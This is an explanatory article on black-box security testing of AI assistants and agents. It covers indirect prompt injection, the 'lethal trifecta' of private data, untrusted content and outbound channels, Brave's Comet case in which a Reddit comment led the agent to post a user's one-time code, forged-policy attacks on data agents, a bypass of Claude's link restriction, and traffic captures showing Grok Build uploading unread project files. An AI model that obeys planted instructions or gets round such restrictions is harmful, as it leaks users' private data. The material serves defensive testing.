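# Black-box security testing of deployed AI products: methods, findings and limits

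## What it means to test an AI product from the outside

Black-box security testing of an AI product means examining a released product without seeing its source code or internal state. The tester uses the product as a customer would, records what it does, and feeds it test content to find out whether an attacker could make it act against its user's interests. The practice comes from ordinary software security. It took a new form after 2022, when companies began to build products around large language models (programs that generate text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time) and then let those products read mail, open web pages and run code.

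### The model and the product around it

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a mailbox, for example. An AI product is the model together with the software around it, and if the model chooses and carries out actions through that software, the product is an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from models by the steps between producing text and finishing a task. A model answers in one pass, while an agent gathers information, picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and repeats the cycle.

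Suppose an assistant can read a user's mail and browse the web, and the user asks it to find last week's hotel booking and check whether the hotel has parking. This small task involves seven parts.

| Part | Its job in the mail assistant | What an outside tester sees of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the next reply or the next request to a tool | Its output, after any filters |
| Hidden instructions | Text from the maker on how to behave and which tools exist | Usually nothing directly |
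| Tools | Functions that search the mailbox, open a page or send a message | Their results, and sometimes their names on screen |
| Memory | Notes that carry over from one conversation to the next | A settings page at best, otherwise changes in later behaviour |
| Client software | The app or browser extension on the user's machine | The running program and the data it sends |
| Servers | The maker's computers, which run the model and often the tools | Only what they exchange with the client |
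| Permissions | What the user lets the assistant read, send or do without asking | The consent screens and settings |

Testing only the model leaves most of an AI product unexamined, because two products can contain the same model and carry very different risks. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that an attack that does little inside an isolated agent with narrow permissions could leak data from an agent with wide access to files and stored passwords. Shahriar and colleagues also report that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once it has tools and memory, so good behaviour in conversation does not show that the product is safe.

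### Black, grey and white boxes

In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines black-box testing as testing that assumes no knowledge of the internal structure of the thing under test. It defines white-box testing as testing that assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of that structure. Grey-box testing is anything in between.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access to an AI system as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training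 data and the developer's own test results. For agents, the partial information in grey-box testing is often more ordinary. Shahriar and colleagues count a copy of the hidden instructions, or a description of the tools, as grey-box access.

In a 2025 government test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had much more than black-box access to OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It could use unreleased prototypes and see the safety monitor's reasoning, and account bans were switched off. OpenAI acknowledged in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that real attackers would have none of these advantages. They let the institute find flaws faster, including some that would have been much harder for an outsider to reach.

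An outside tester of the mail assistant has four kinds of evidence. The plainest is the assistant's replies, such as a statement that the hotel has parking. The second is the actions it takes through its tools, such as opening the hotel's page or drafting a message. The third is side effects that remain afterwards, such as a new note in memory or a visit in the log of a web server that the tester runs. The fourth is the traffic between the client and the maker's servers. Testers can record this on their own machines, which is called traffic inspection. If the maker's servers fetch the hotel page themselves, that request never crosses the tester's machine and appears only in the log of the server that hosts the page.

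*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. This access yields evidence about the actual system, works regardless of what is inside, and makes it easy to repeat queries. The drawback is that testers often cannot tell which part of the system produced a result. Suppose the tester plants an instruction in an email and the assistant ignores it. The model may have recognised the text as untrustworthy, a filter may have removed it first, or the assistant may have lacked permission to act. Casper and colleagues likewise object that a black-box tester cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

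Attackers mostly work under the same limits, but most of the attacks on agents that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed succeed with black-box access.

### When content becomes a command

Prompt injection is the dominant attack in this field. It uses text that should have no authority over a model to change what the model does. In the direct form, the user types that text into the product. In the indirect form, a third party puts instructions in content the product will read, such as a web page or an email, and the product follows them as if the user had given them. NIST (2025) notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that the victim is often the user. For the mail assistant, a stranger's email could carry instructions to collect private messages and send them out. Moving private data to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration.

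Indirect prompt injection dates from early 2023. Until then, discussion had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, examined attacks in which the attacker only wrote text that the model later retrieved. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, mail, an address book and memory. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing could reach a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which they described as "completely black-box", and the code-completion product GitHub Copilot.

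Planted text steered both the mock assistants and Bing Chat. One mock assistant passed the attacker's message on to the user's contacts. Another saved part of it to memory and was influenced by it again in a later session, when the user asked about the earlier conversation. Bing Chat ended a conversation if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but similar text got through when it came from a web page. The injections worked less well on Copilot, where they lost much of their effect inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that the attack worked on a product in public use but did not report how often it succeeded.

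Prompt injection works because the software around the model joins the maker's hidden instructions, the user's request and the fetched email into a single sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack that gets a database to run data as a command. Programmers cured that problem by sending the database the command and the data separately, so that it could never mistake one for the other, but a language model has no such separation inside it. He gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that reads a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

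Developers label each part of a model's input as, for example, the user's words or a tool's output, and they train the model to give the parts different weight depending on the label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence about what goes wrong inside the model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal state, which role it was assigning to a piece of text. They used identical passages under different labels for training, so the classifiers could learn only from the label. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the passages of model reasoning were classified as reasoning with an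 average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with the labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The role the model assigned therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the writing rather than the label.

That conversation was a case study on one small model, but the team also looked at 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles, and 70% of the time when they measured the most.

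Models don't obey everything they read. In one of the team's tests, on OpenAI models from 2025, standard injections succeeded in 26% of attempts on one model and 0–2% on each of the others. The dispute is over what that resistance consists of. Ye and colleagues think that models have mostly memorised familiar attacks. If so, new wording will keep getting through. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely, and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. His view is a judgement rather than a proof, but it explains why a tester of the mail assistant should care as much about its permissions as about its replies.

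Models can mistake ordinary text for an instruction even when there is no attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) examines harmless examples, such as a leftover to-do item or a formatting hint. Testers can therefore look for this confusion without using harmful content.

### Who does the testing

Independent researchers have found many of the published flaws. One of them, Johann Rehberger, published a report a day in August 2025 as the Month of AI Bugs. Willison (2025) writes in *The Summer of Johann* that Rehberger's stated aim was to let users protect themselves. Rehberger went public on several flaws that vendors had left unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Academics such as Greshake's team want results that hold beyond one product, so they tend to build mock systems as well as testing real ones.

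Consultancies and penetration testers, including IBM's, work for clients who want to know about weaknesses before criminals find them. AI developers also bring in outside teams. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI asked its teams to attack its defences from end to end, as a "determined and well-resourced adversary" would.

Companies that sell security products have a commercial motive to publicize the flaws they find. Aurascape, for example, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent feature in August 2025. OpenAI patched it within two weeks, and Aurascape then issued a press release quoting its head of marketing. A rival maker of AI products would also have a commercial motive, and would want to know whether its own product has the same flaw. These motives give a reader reason to check how the company describes a flaw's severity, though they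 don't make the finding false.

Government institutes aim to inform governments about the risks and help developers strengthen their systems, according to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Contest entrants want to beat the target, while the organisers want the record of their attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest with more than 400 participants, and CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own measurements.

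### Hijacked products and harmful speech

In the kind of security testing described here, the tester wants to know whether an outsider can reach a user's data, accounts or machine. The victim of such an attack is usually the user. Much public discussion of AI testing is instead about whether a user can get a model to say something its maker has forbidden, usually with a jailbreak, which is text that gets the model past its own refusals. In that case the user is the attacker, and the possible victims are other people.

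Both kinds of test can be run on the same product. In 2025, OpenAI had CAISI look for ways to take control of a ChatGPT Agent session and impersonate its user on other websites, while UK AISI looked for jailbreaks that would defeat the same product's biological safeguards. The techniques also overlap, since NIST notes that attackers can put jailbreak methods inside an indirect injection. The tests therefore differ in who is harmed and what counts as success.

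Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, make this distinction in their rules. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent or leaks the user's sensitive information. It excludes general jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. These rules are for OpenAI's *Safety* Bug Bounty, and conventional software vulnerabilities go to a separate *Security* programme. Google also excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty but encourages people to report them by other routes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

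### From map to retest

Testing tends to follow the same order, whoever does it. The tester first maps the product, listing what it can read, what it can do and whose permission it needs. (Threat modelling begins similarly, but from the design.) The tester then observes normal use to learn what ordinary server requests look like, so that strange ones can be recognised. After that, the tester sends probes, which are test inputs each meant to answer one question. For the mail assistant, a first probe might be an email containing a harmless instruction, sent to an account the tester owns.

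A single success needs confirmation, since a model can respond differently to the same input. Greshake and colleagues set their mock assistants to minimise that randomness, but a released product may not offer that control, so the tester has to repeat the probe and count how often it works. OpenAI's bounty requires a hijack to work at least 50% of the time. A tester can confirm a data leak more directly by planting a canary, a unique fake secret, in the account. If the canary turns up on a server that shouldn't have it, the data got out.

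The tester then reports the flaw to the maker, in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and tests again after the fix. UK AISI and OpenAI worked in such rounds through the summer of 2025, with OpenAI strengthening its safeguards between the institute's tests. Retesting also matters when nobody has reported a flaw. NIST warns that an evaluation measures a model at one moment, and the maker of a hosted product can change the model, the hidden instructions or the tools overnight without the user installing anything.

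## Using the product and planting test content in what it reads

For the simplest method, the tester needs little more than an account. The tester gives the product ordinary tasks to learn what it can read and do, then places harmless test instructions in content it will read and checks whether it follows them.

### Mapping the product by using it

A tester might ask the mail assistant to summarise yesterday's mail, look something up on the web and draft a reply. After each task, the tester writes down what the assistant read, what it did, and where it stopped to ask for approval. The tester then starts a new conversation to check what the assistant has retained.

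Ordinary use can reveal features the maker never announced. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT for twenty years of air-quality data for Los Angeles. He noticed an unfamiliar tool name in the reasoning on screen and could find no documentation for it. As Willison (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, he asked ChatGPT what the tool was for, and it replied that the tool fetched files from the web into the isolated computer where ChatGPT runs code. He then had ChatGPT use the tool to fetch a file from a server whose logs he could read. The request came from a Microsoft data centre in Iowa, so the tool was real and ran on hosted machines.

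Testers need at least two sessions to map what an agent carries over from one to the next. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) describes several days spent reconstructing an agent that OpenAI had released that July for work across a user's mail, files and calendars. In one task Shlok signed in to Google and switched Wikipedia to dark mode, and a new task kept both the login and the setting. He also found that the agent left other tasks' working folders alone by default but could open and change files there if told to, which ordinary use would not have revealed.

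The exceptions to approval requirements matter most, and even one that seems harmless can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without asking. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports that when the user opened one of those messages, its images could pass data to an outside server. Approvals can also outlast the task in which the user gave them. ChatGPT Work keeps a list of sites the agent may act on, with some approvals limited to one conversation and others covering all of them, so a tester should check whether an earlier approval still applies in a later task.

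### Why the product's own description is weak evidence

Asking the product what it can do is much quicker. In April 2026, Willison asked Meta's assistant what tools it had and got detailed descriptions of 16. They included a tool for searching the Instagram, Threads and Facebook posts that the user can see, and another for linking a Gmail or Outlook account (Willison, 2026, *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*).

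Such a list of tools is a good set of things to check, but the model generates it like any other text, so it can leave a tool out or make one up. The maker may also have told the model to keep its tools secret, and Willison gave Meta credit for not doing so. A model's claims about its rules are even weaker evidence. If the mail assistant says it never sends anything without approval, it may be repeating an instruction from its maker. Its reply doesn't show that the software around it would block an unapproved message.

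Using a tool shows whether its description is accurate. The description of Meta's code tool listed Python 3.9, so Willison had the assistant run code that printed the version, which was 3.9.25. According to another description, generated images were saved where code could reach them, so he generated a picture of a raccoon and had code analyse it.

The log of commands and outputs in ChatGPT's activity panel is better evidence of what it ran than its reply because, as Willison points out, the reply might include a false claim to have run a command, but ChatGPT can't fake the log. A log on the tester's own server is better still, because it doesn't depend on the product.

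Testers can occasionally compare what they find with a published text. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes the hidden instructions for its Claude chat apps, including earlier versions, but not those for its agents Claude Cowork and Claude Code. Testers can learn from published instructions what the maker told the model, but they still have to find out whether the model complies.

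### The lethal trifecta

A finished map can run to dozens of tools, and the tester needs some way to decide which combinations are dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed looking for three capabilities in the same agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

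An agent with all three capabilities can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker. The mail assistant has all three because it can search the mailbox, read email from strangers and send messages. A mail tool provides both the private data and the untrusted content, since anyone can write to the user. The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook, because loading an image or showing a link for the user to click may be enough. Users can also create the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from different makers, so a map of the default product may miss risks its users face.

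Testers can use the trifecta to decide where to look, but it doesn't show that an attack works, and a restriction that seems to remove one capability needs its own test. Willison tested one such restriction by asking ChatGPT's download tool to open a web address with extra data in it. The tool refused because the address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. Another tool accepted a short address of this kind but blocked a longer one that contained his earlier prompts. He thought the arrangement was probably safe but wondered how it would hold up against an experienced attacker. He also noted that Claude had a similar restriction.

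Six months later, the researcher Ayush Paul got around Claude's version. The rule let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened, and he used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the exception. A few attempts by one user could not have shown how strong either product's restriction was, though ChatGPT's may well be stronger than Claude's was.

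Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three capabilities. The best evidence against him is a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. It covered Claude Code in "auto mode", where the product decides which actions to allow without asking the user each time. Trajectory Labs used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of its 720 attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded. In August 2026, Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. The result is impressive for the scenarios tried, but attackers can try others.

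The trifecta also covers only data theft. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. But OpenAI warns that planted instructions could still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers while the mode is on.

### Planting a harmless instruction

After mapping what the product reads, the tester picks one kind of content and plants a harmless instruction whose effect is easy to see. For example, a test email to the mail assistant might include an instruction to end any summary with a made-up word.

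Even this small probe is easy to misread. An accurate summary might quote the strange word when reporting that the email asks for it, so the tester has to distinguish reporting the instruction from following it. It also helps to run the same task without the planted text, and to ask an ordinary question about the email to check that the assistant read it.

If a planted instruction gets the assistant to include a chosen word in its summary, the tester knows that planted text can influence what the assistant writes. The same text may still fail to trigger the assistant's tools, because filters and approvals may restrict them. To test this, the tester can plant a request for a harmless action, such as adding an entry to a test calendar, and see whether the entry appears and whether the assistant asks the user first.

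Because outputs vary, the tester then repeats the probe, starting each attempt from the same state. If the assistant saved something to memory during the first attempt, the second would test it under different conditions.

Writing probes like these by hand takes patience, but the tester can fit each one to a particular product's tools. In the first half of August 2025, Johann Rehberger published reports on ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Google Jules and several other products, according to Willison's list. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin, a coding agent.

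Anyone who wants to check a result needs to know:

- the version of the app and the model, with the date of the test
- the settings, including which tools were connected and which approvals were on
- the account tier
- the number of attempts, including the failures
- the effect, described as what the tester saw

### Brave's test of Comet

In July 2025, the browser maker Brave examined Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity with an assistant that can act on web pages for its user. Brave was building a similar assistant and wanted to compare its design with others. Chaikin and Sahib describe the examination in *Agentic Browser Security*. Brave competes with Perplexity, but it also published a demonstration.

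The testers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. A user opened the page and clicked Comet's summarise button. Without further input, the assistant collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from their open Gmail account, then posted both publicly under the comment. With these, an attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account.

All three parts of the trifecta were present, and the data left in an ordinary reply on a public website. Browsers have long had rules that stop one site from reading a user's data on another. Those rules didn't help here because the assistant moved between sites with the user's own access. The attacker only needed to write a comment on a website, not to control one.

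Brave gives these dates for 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is patched |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
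| After publication | Brave finds that Perplexity has not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reports it again |

The demonstration is strong evidence that the attack was possible, because it produced a publicly visible post. It is much weaker evidence of how often the attack worked, because Chaikin and Sahib don't report the number of attempts, the version of Comet or the settings. These omissions matter most for the final test on 13 August. The patch may have stopped the original text but not a later variation, or the attack may still have worked some of the time and happened to fail in the final test. A count of attempts would at least help readers judge how likely the second explanation is.

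Chaikin and Sahib also explain that this happened because Comet passed page content to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. The assistant's behaviour fits this explanation, but alone it can't rule out others, such as that Comet labelled the page as untrusted and the model ignored the label.

Two of their recommendations are easy to check from outside. They want browsers to ask the user right before a sensitive action such as sending an email, and to keep the assistant's powers separate from casual browsing. A tester can see whether a product does either just by using it. (The security firm Trail of Bits also audited Comet, but started from a threat model.)

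### Six data-analysis agents

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 14 attack techniques on six agents that answer questions about company databases. Four were open-source: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two were commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, which the team tested from outside in May 2026 through their normal interfaces, with default controls in place.

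The attacker in the study is either an outsider who supplies data to the company or an employee who can question the agent. Neither can change the agent's code or its rules. The attacks have three goals:

- **Hijack**: make the agent do something unauthorised or reveal protected data. Any unauthorised effect counts as a success.
- **Mislead**: make it give a wrong answer, for instance by planting a document with a false rule for calculating revenue. The answer has to land within 10% of the attacker's chosen figure.
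- **Drain**: make it waste computing resources. The task has to use more than five times the tokens or the time of a normal one.

The team wrote five versions of each technique and fitted each to five databases, which made 350 test inputs. They finalized all of these before running any, so they could not tune the attacks to the results. BigQuery's agent works only with the database language SQL, which ruled out three techniques and left 275 inputs. Extra runs on different models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

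The published rates for the commercial services add up to these counts of successful attacks:

| Goal | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack | 1 of 150 | 18 of 125 |
| Mislead | 57 of 100 | 45 of 75 |
| Drain | 55 of 100 | 7 of 75 |

On Databricks, planted code, planted database queries and long conversations meant to make the agent lose track of its rules all failed. The only success came from combining permitted queries to reconstruct protected data. On BigQuery, planted queries and long conversations each worked in 6 of 25 tests. Forged claims about who was allowed to see what failed on both services but worked in 24–56% of tests on the open-source agents.

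When the team instead planted a forged policy document that looked newer or more complete than the real one, the attack succeeded in 80% of tests on Databricks and 88% on BigQuery, against at most 68% on any open-source agent. For BigQuery, though, the team supplied the false evidence as plain text, which skipped the step where the service extracts text from files. The BigQuery results therefore apply only once an attacker has got the false evidence to the agent.

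Wang and colleagues write that both services remain exposed to most drain attacks. Their results support this for Databricks but hardly for BigQuery, where the three techniques they could try succeeded in 12%, 16% and 0% of tests. It is also unclear how they scored these attacks, because success depends on tokens and running time, and they say only the open-source agents expose the records needed to measure resource use.

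The reason for Databricks' resistance is uncertain too. In many failed hijacks, the agent cited a policy it had to follow, and the team concluded that strong, persistent policy instructions help. That may be right, but the evidence is the agent's own account of its behaviour. Databricks also ran with access controls that could have stopped some of the attacks regardless of the model's output.

DataInterpreter shows how a low attack success rate can mislead. Hijack attempts against it failed 76% of the time, a rate similar to or higher than LAMBDA's, but mostly because it often could not connect to the database and so never read the planted content. Successful attacks were more likely than those on any other open-source agent to reach the host machine, the network or files outside the permitted area. Testers therefore need to confirm that the product read the test content before counting a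 failed attack as resistance.

The extra runs show why testers should record the model's version. The team changed the model but kept the rest of DB-GPT's software the same. Planted documents that contradicted the database succeeded in 52% of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in 8–12% with three other models, and no model blocked every attack.

Each input ran only once on each system, so the results show how an attack fares across the five versions and five databases, but not how often it would work if repeated. A result of 0 in 25 does not mean that the true rate is zero.

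### Where direct testing breaks down

Some features don't appear in ordinary use. Shlok found that ChatGPT Work had a directory of more than 1,000 plugins, which connect it to outside services, but never suggested one that he hadn't installed. When he asked it to find flights and hotels, it searched the web, and it didn't offer the Expedia plugin even when he named Expedia. A tester who gave it only travel tasks would have concluded that it had no special access to travel sites, although users who had installed the plugin would have had that access.

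Makers also release features to some accounts before others. When Willison came across ChatGPT's new tools, he suspected he was in a preview, so he repeated his experiments in a free account and found the same tools there. This check is easy, but it only covers the accounts the tester has. OpenAI had released a feature for moving coding tasks to a remote computer, but Shlok couldn't get it to work. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a feature is broken or hasn't reached the account yet.

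The same name can cover different products. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that "ChatGPT Work" covered two agents, one running in OpenAI's cloud and one working directly on the user's computer, and that neither was available to free users. The cloud agent could run code with internet access. The code environment he had examined in ordinary ChatGPT in January could not make outside requests of its own. A tester who reported on "ChatGPT" after trying only the free chat product would have missed a possible way for data to leave.

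Unrepeatable outputs are harder to handle, because using more accounts doesn't help. If a planted instruction works once and then fails ten times, the product may follow it about one time in eleven, or the maker may have changed something after the first attempt. The tester can save screenshots and any server logs to prove that the effect happened, but usually can't go back to the earlier version of a hosted product to find out why.

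## Inspecting the traffic between the product and its servers

Traffic inspection can reveal data that an AI product sends but doesn't show in its replies or activity log. For example, a coding agent could answer "OK" while uploading an entire project.

### Reading encrypted traffic

Most of this traffic is encrypted. A tester who only records it can usually tell which servers the product contacted and how much data it sent, but can't read the data. The tester can learn more by controlling one end of the connection.

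When the mail assistant's app connects to its maker's server, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that proves its identity. The app accepts the certificate if an authority on the computer's trusted list has signed it. The tester runs a proxy, a program that sits between the app and the internet, and adds the proxy's signing authority to that list. The proxy can then impersonate the maker's server. The app encrypts its data for the proxy, which decrypts it, saves a copy, encrypts it again and forwards it to the real server. A stranger on the same network can't do this, because the tester's computer doesn't trust the stranger's certificates.

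Some apps accept only certificates that their makers chose in advance, so they won't connect through a proxy. That failure is obvious. It is worse if part of an app bypasses the proxy, because the capture then looks complete when it isn't. Pye met this problem early in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, a 2025 test of seven coding agents for the firm Chaser Systems, and got around it by running each agent in an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was through the proxy.

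Decrypted data can still be hard to read. The coding editor Cursor packed its messages in a compact binary format and encoded parts of them again, so Pye could read only fragments.

### Canaries and control runs

A 50 MB upload shows a tester that a lot of data left the machine, but not which files it came from. Testers can find out by putting a different canary (a unique string) in each file beforehand, then searching the captured data for those strings.

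Finding a canary is much stronger evidence than failing to find one, since the product may have compressed or encoded the text. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026) therefore unpacked compressed data and searched for each piece of test information in many forms, including common encodings and hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text). This kind of search would still miss data that the product had encrypted separately.

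A control run repeats the test without the one factor under study. If a coding agent sends a file of passwords after the tester asks it to read the whole folder, its maker can fairly reply that the tester asked for that. A second run, in which the tester tells the agent not to open any files, shows whether it sends the password file anyway.

### The Grok Build captures

The best-known use of these methods on an AI product is from July 2026, when a researcher who publishes as cereblab examined Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI (also called SpaceXAI). *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) reports a test of version 0.2.93 with a normal consumer login. The agent sent data over two channels, one for requests to the model and one for uploads to storage.

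cereblab planted canaries in a test project, including a fake key and a fake database password in the kind of file where developers keep real ones. After Grok Build read the files, both fake secrets appeared word for word in a request to the model. They were also in an archive of the session that the agent had prepared for the storage channel. As cereblab concedes, a cloud agent has to send its model the files it reads. The complaint was that nothing had masked the secrets, and that the agent also sent them to storage. The fake secrets weren't in the format of real keys, however, so a filter that recognises real keys might still exist.

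In a control run, cereblab then told the agent to reply "OK" and read no files. The canary from an unread file appeared in none of the captured requests to the model. This did not show that unread files stayed on the machine, because cereblab had not been able to unpack the project upload on the storage channel, and the result covered only the model channel.

The amount of data on the two channels suggested something quite different. In a session with a 12 GB project of random files, the model channel carried 196,705 bytes, or about 192 KB. The storage channel carried 5,476,083,317 bytes, or 5.10 GiB, in 73 chunks of about 75 MB each, and it was still going when cereblab stopped recording. The ratio is:

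5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,800

Random files can't be compressed much, so 192 KB could not have contained them. The agent was uploading gigabytes that its model had never read. The uploads continued after the account had used up its free allowance and the model had stopped answering.

This ratio is good evidence that the upload didn't depend on what the model read, but it isn't an estimate of what a typical user's machine sent. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* put it at about 26,000 and described it as how much more data the agent sent than the task needed, but the figure depends on the size of the test project and on when cereblab stopped recording. A later upload of a 47-file project came to only 152,102 bytes.

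The volume also didn't reveal the contents, so cereblab went back to canaries. In the decisive test, cereblab planted one in a file in a real project and told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files. The agent uploaded a Git bundle, a single file that holds a project and its recorded history. cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured upload and found the unread file with its canary intact. The same test on an unrelated project gave the same result.

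A project's history matters because developers sometimes save a password by mistake and delete it later. Deleting it from the current files doesn't remove it from earlier versions, so The Hacker News advised users to replace any password or key in the history.

### What cereblab did not prove

cereblab published a list of gaps alongside the findings. The captures show that data left the machine and that xAI's server accepted it, but cereblab did not prove that xAI trained on it. Several other points remained open:

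- The 12 GB upload might not have finished, because cereblab stopped recording partway.
- cereblab had watched uploads from three smaller test projects but had not kept the logs.
- xAI might have documented the upload somewhere, since cereblab checked only the installation and quick-start material.
- Some untested setting or type of account might have prevented the upload.

The tests by cereblab also didn't cover files that a developer had told Git to ignore. The Hacker News wrote that such files stayed out of the bundle if the developer had never saved them to the Git history, which follows from how Git bundles work. But Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who reported seeing the agent upload a whole home folder, including a password manager's database, photos and videos. If the report is accurate, more than a project's tracked files left the machine,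 but cereblab's tests can't confirm it or rule it out.

cereblab also withdrew an earlier conclusion, which was that the large uploads failed and the agent deleted them locally. It rested on a reading of network use by a single process, which came to less than 1 MB. A separate process was handling the uploads, and some of the data went straight to Google's servers without touching xAI's address. The measurement was accurate for the process it covered, but that was the wrong process. cereblab also stopped treating the agent's emptying upload queue as evidence, because the queue empties whether an upload succeeds or the agent gives up on it.

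### Which settings stopped the upload

Grok Build had a setting called "Improve the model", and many users would have expected turning it off to keep their code on their machines. cereblab turned it off before the decisive test, but Grok Build uploaded the project anyway, and the server's settings message still listed uploads as enabled. The setting governed training, so it could work as designed without affecting uploads.

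The uploads stopped on 13 July. According to The Hacker News, cereblab retested the same version six times and saw no storage uploads. The server was now sending an instruction that disabled them, and a second developer received the same instruction on his account. Since nobody had installed an update, xAI must have made the change on its own servers. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so the company could turn uploads back on from its servers.

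xAI also introduced a privacy command. cereblab tested that too, and found that it changed what xAI would keep and not what the agent sent. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* reports that records of the session still went out in full during this test. That seems to conflict with the six clean retests, but Arize doesn't date the test, and it may have come before the switch.

Another developer, wetlink, confirmed the behaviour in a comment on cereblab's page, though with weaker evidence. wetlink's logs contained 339 entries for uploads the agent had queued, including some from a session that covered an entire home folder, but a queued upload hasn't necessarily left the machine.

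wetlink then tested ways to switch the uploads off. One local setting blocked the project upload even when other settings tried to force it. Two more seemed to do nothing, and wetlink told readers that the program ignored them. That was wrong, as wetlink soon explained. Other settings left on the test machine had overridden them, and on a clean machine they worked. A control run in a clean environment would have caught the mistake before publication.

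### SpaceXAI's response

SpaceXAI responded on X instead of issuing a security advisory. It said it never stored code from business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, and it pointed other users to the privacy command. Musk promised that everything users had uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". He also wrote that keeping some data helped with debugging and that the company always respected privacy settings, according to Gergely in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*.

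On 15 July the company released Grok Build's source code. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, it said that it had kept data by default during the early beta, had stopped doing so for all users as of 12 July, and was deleting the data it had kept. It also claimed that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". cereblab's test seems to contradict this, but the company didn't name the setting it meant. If it meant the local setting that wetlink found, the claim may be true, though few users would have known about it.

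The captures disprove an earlier marketing claim by xAI. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that the company had advertised the tool with the words "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session".

Willison found remnants of the upload code in the published source, including an upload function that now returned only an error. This is evidence about the published code, but users who install the ready-made program have to trust that SpaceXAI built it from the same source. The company has not explained why it collected whole projects. Axios noted that nobody outside the company knew how many users the uploads had affected, how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had looked at it, or how a customer could check that it was gone.

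### Other coding agents

Every cloud coding agent sends some code, so a tester needs to compare a product with others before calling it unusual. cereblab ran similar tests on three competitors. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex uploaded no project bundle. Google's Gemini agent uploaded none while idle, but it hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task, so its result is incomplete.

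Pye's test a year earlier was broader. Between July and September 2025, Pye gave the same tasks to Junie, Gemini, Codex, Claude Code, Zed, Copilot and Cursor. Each agent had to explore the project for a small Flappy Bird game, add a leaderboard that used a database, save and push the changes, run the tests, and upload the test report to a public file-sharing site. Pye then asked each agent for details of cloud login credentials stored outside the project.

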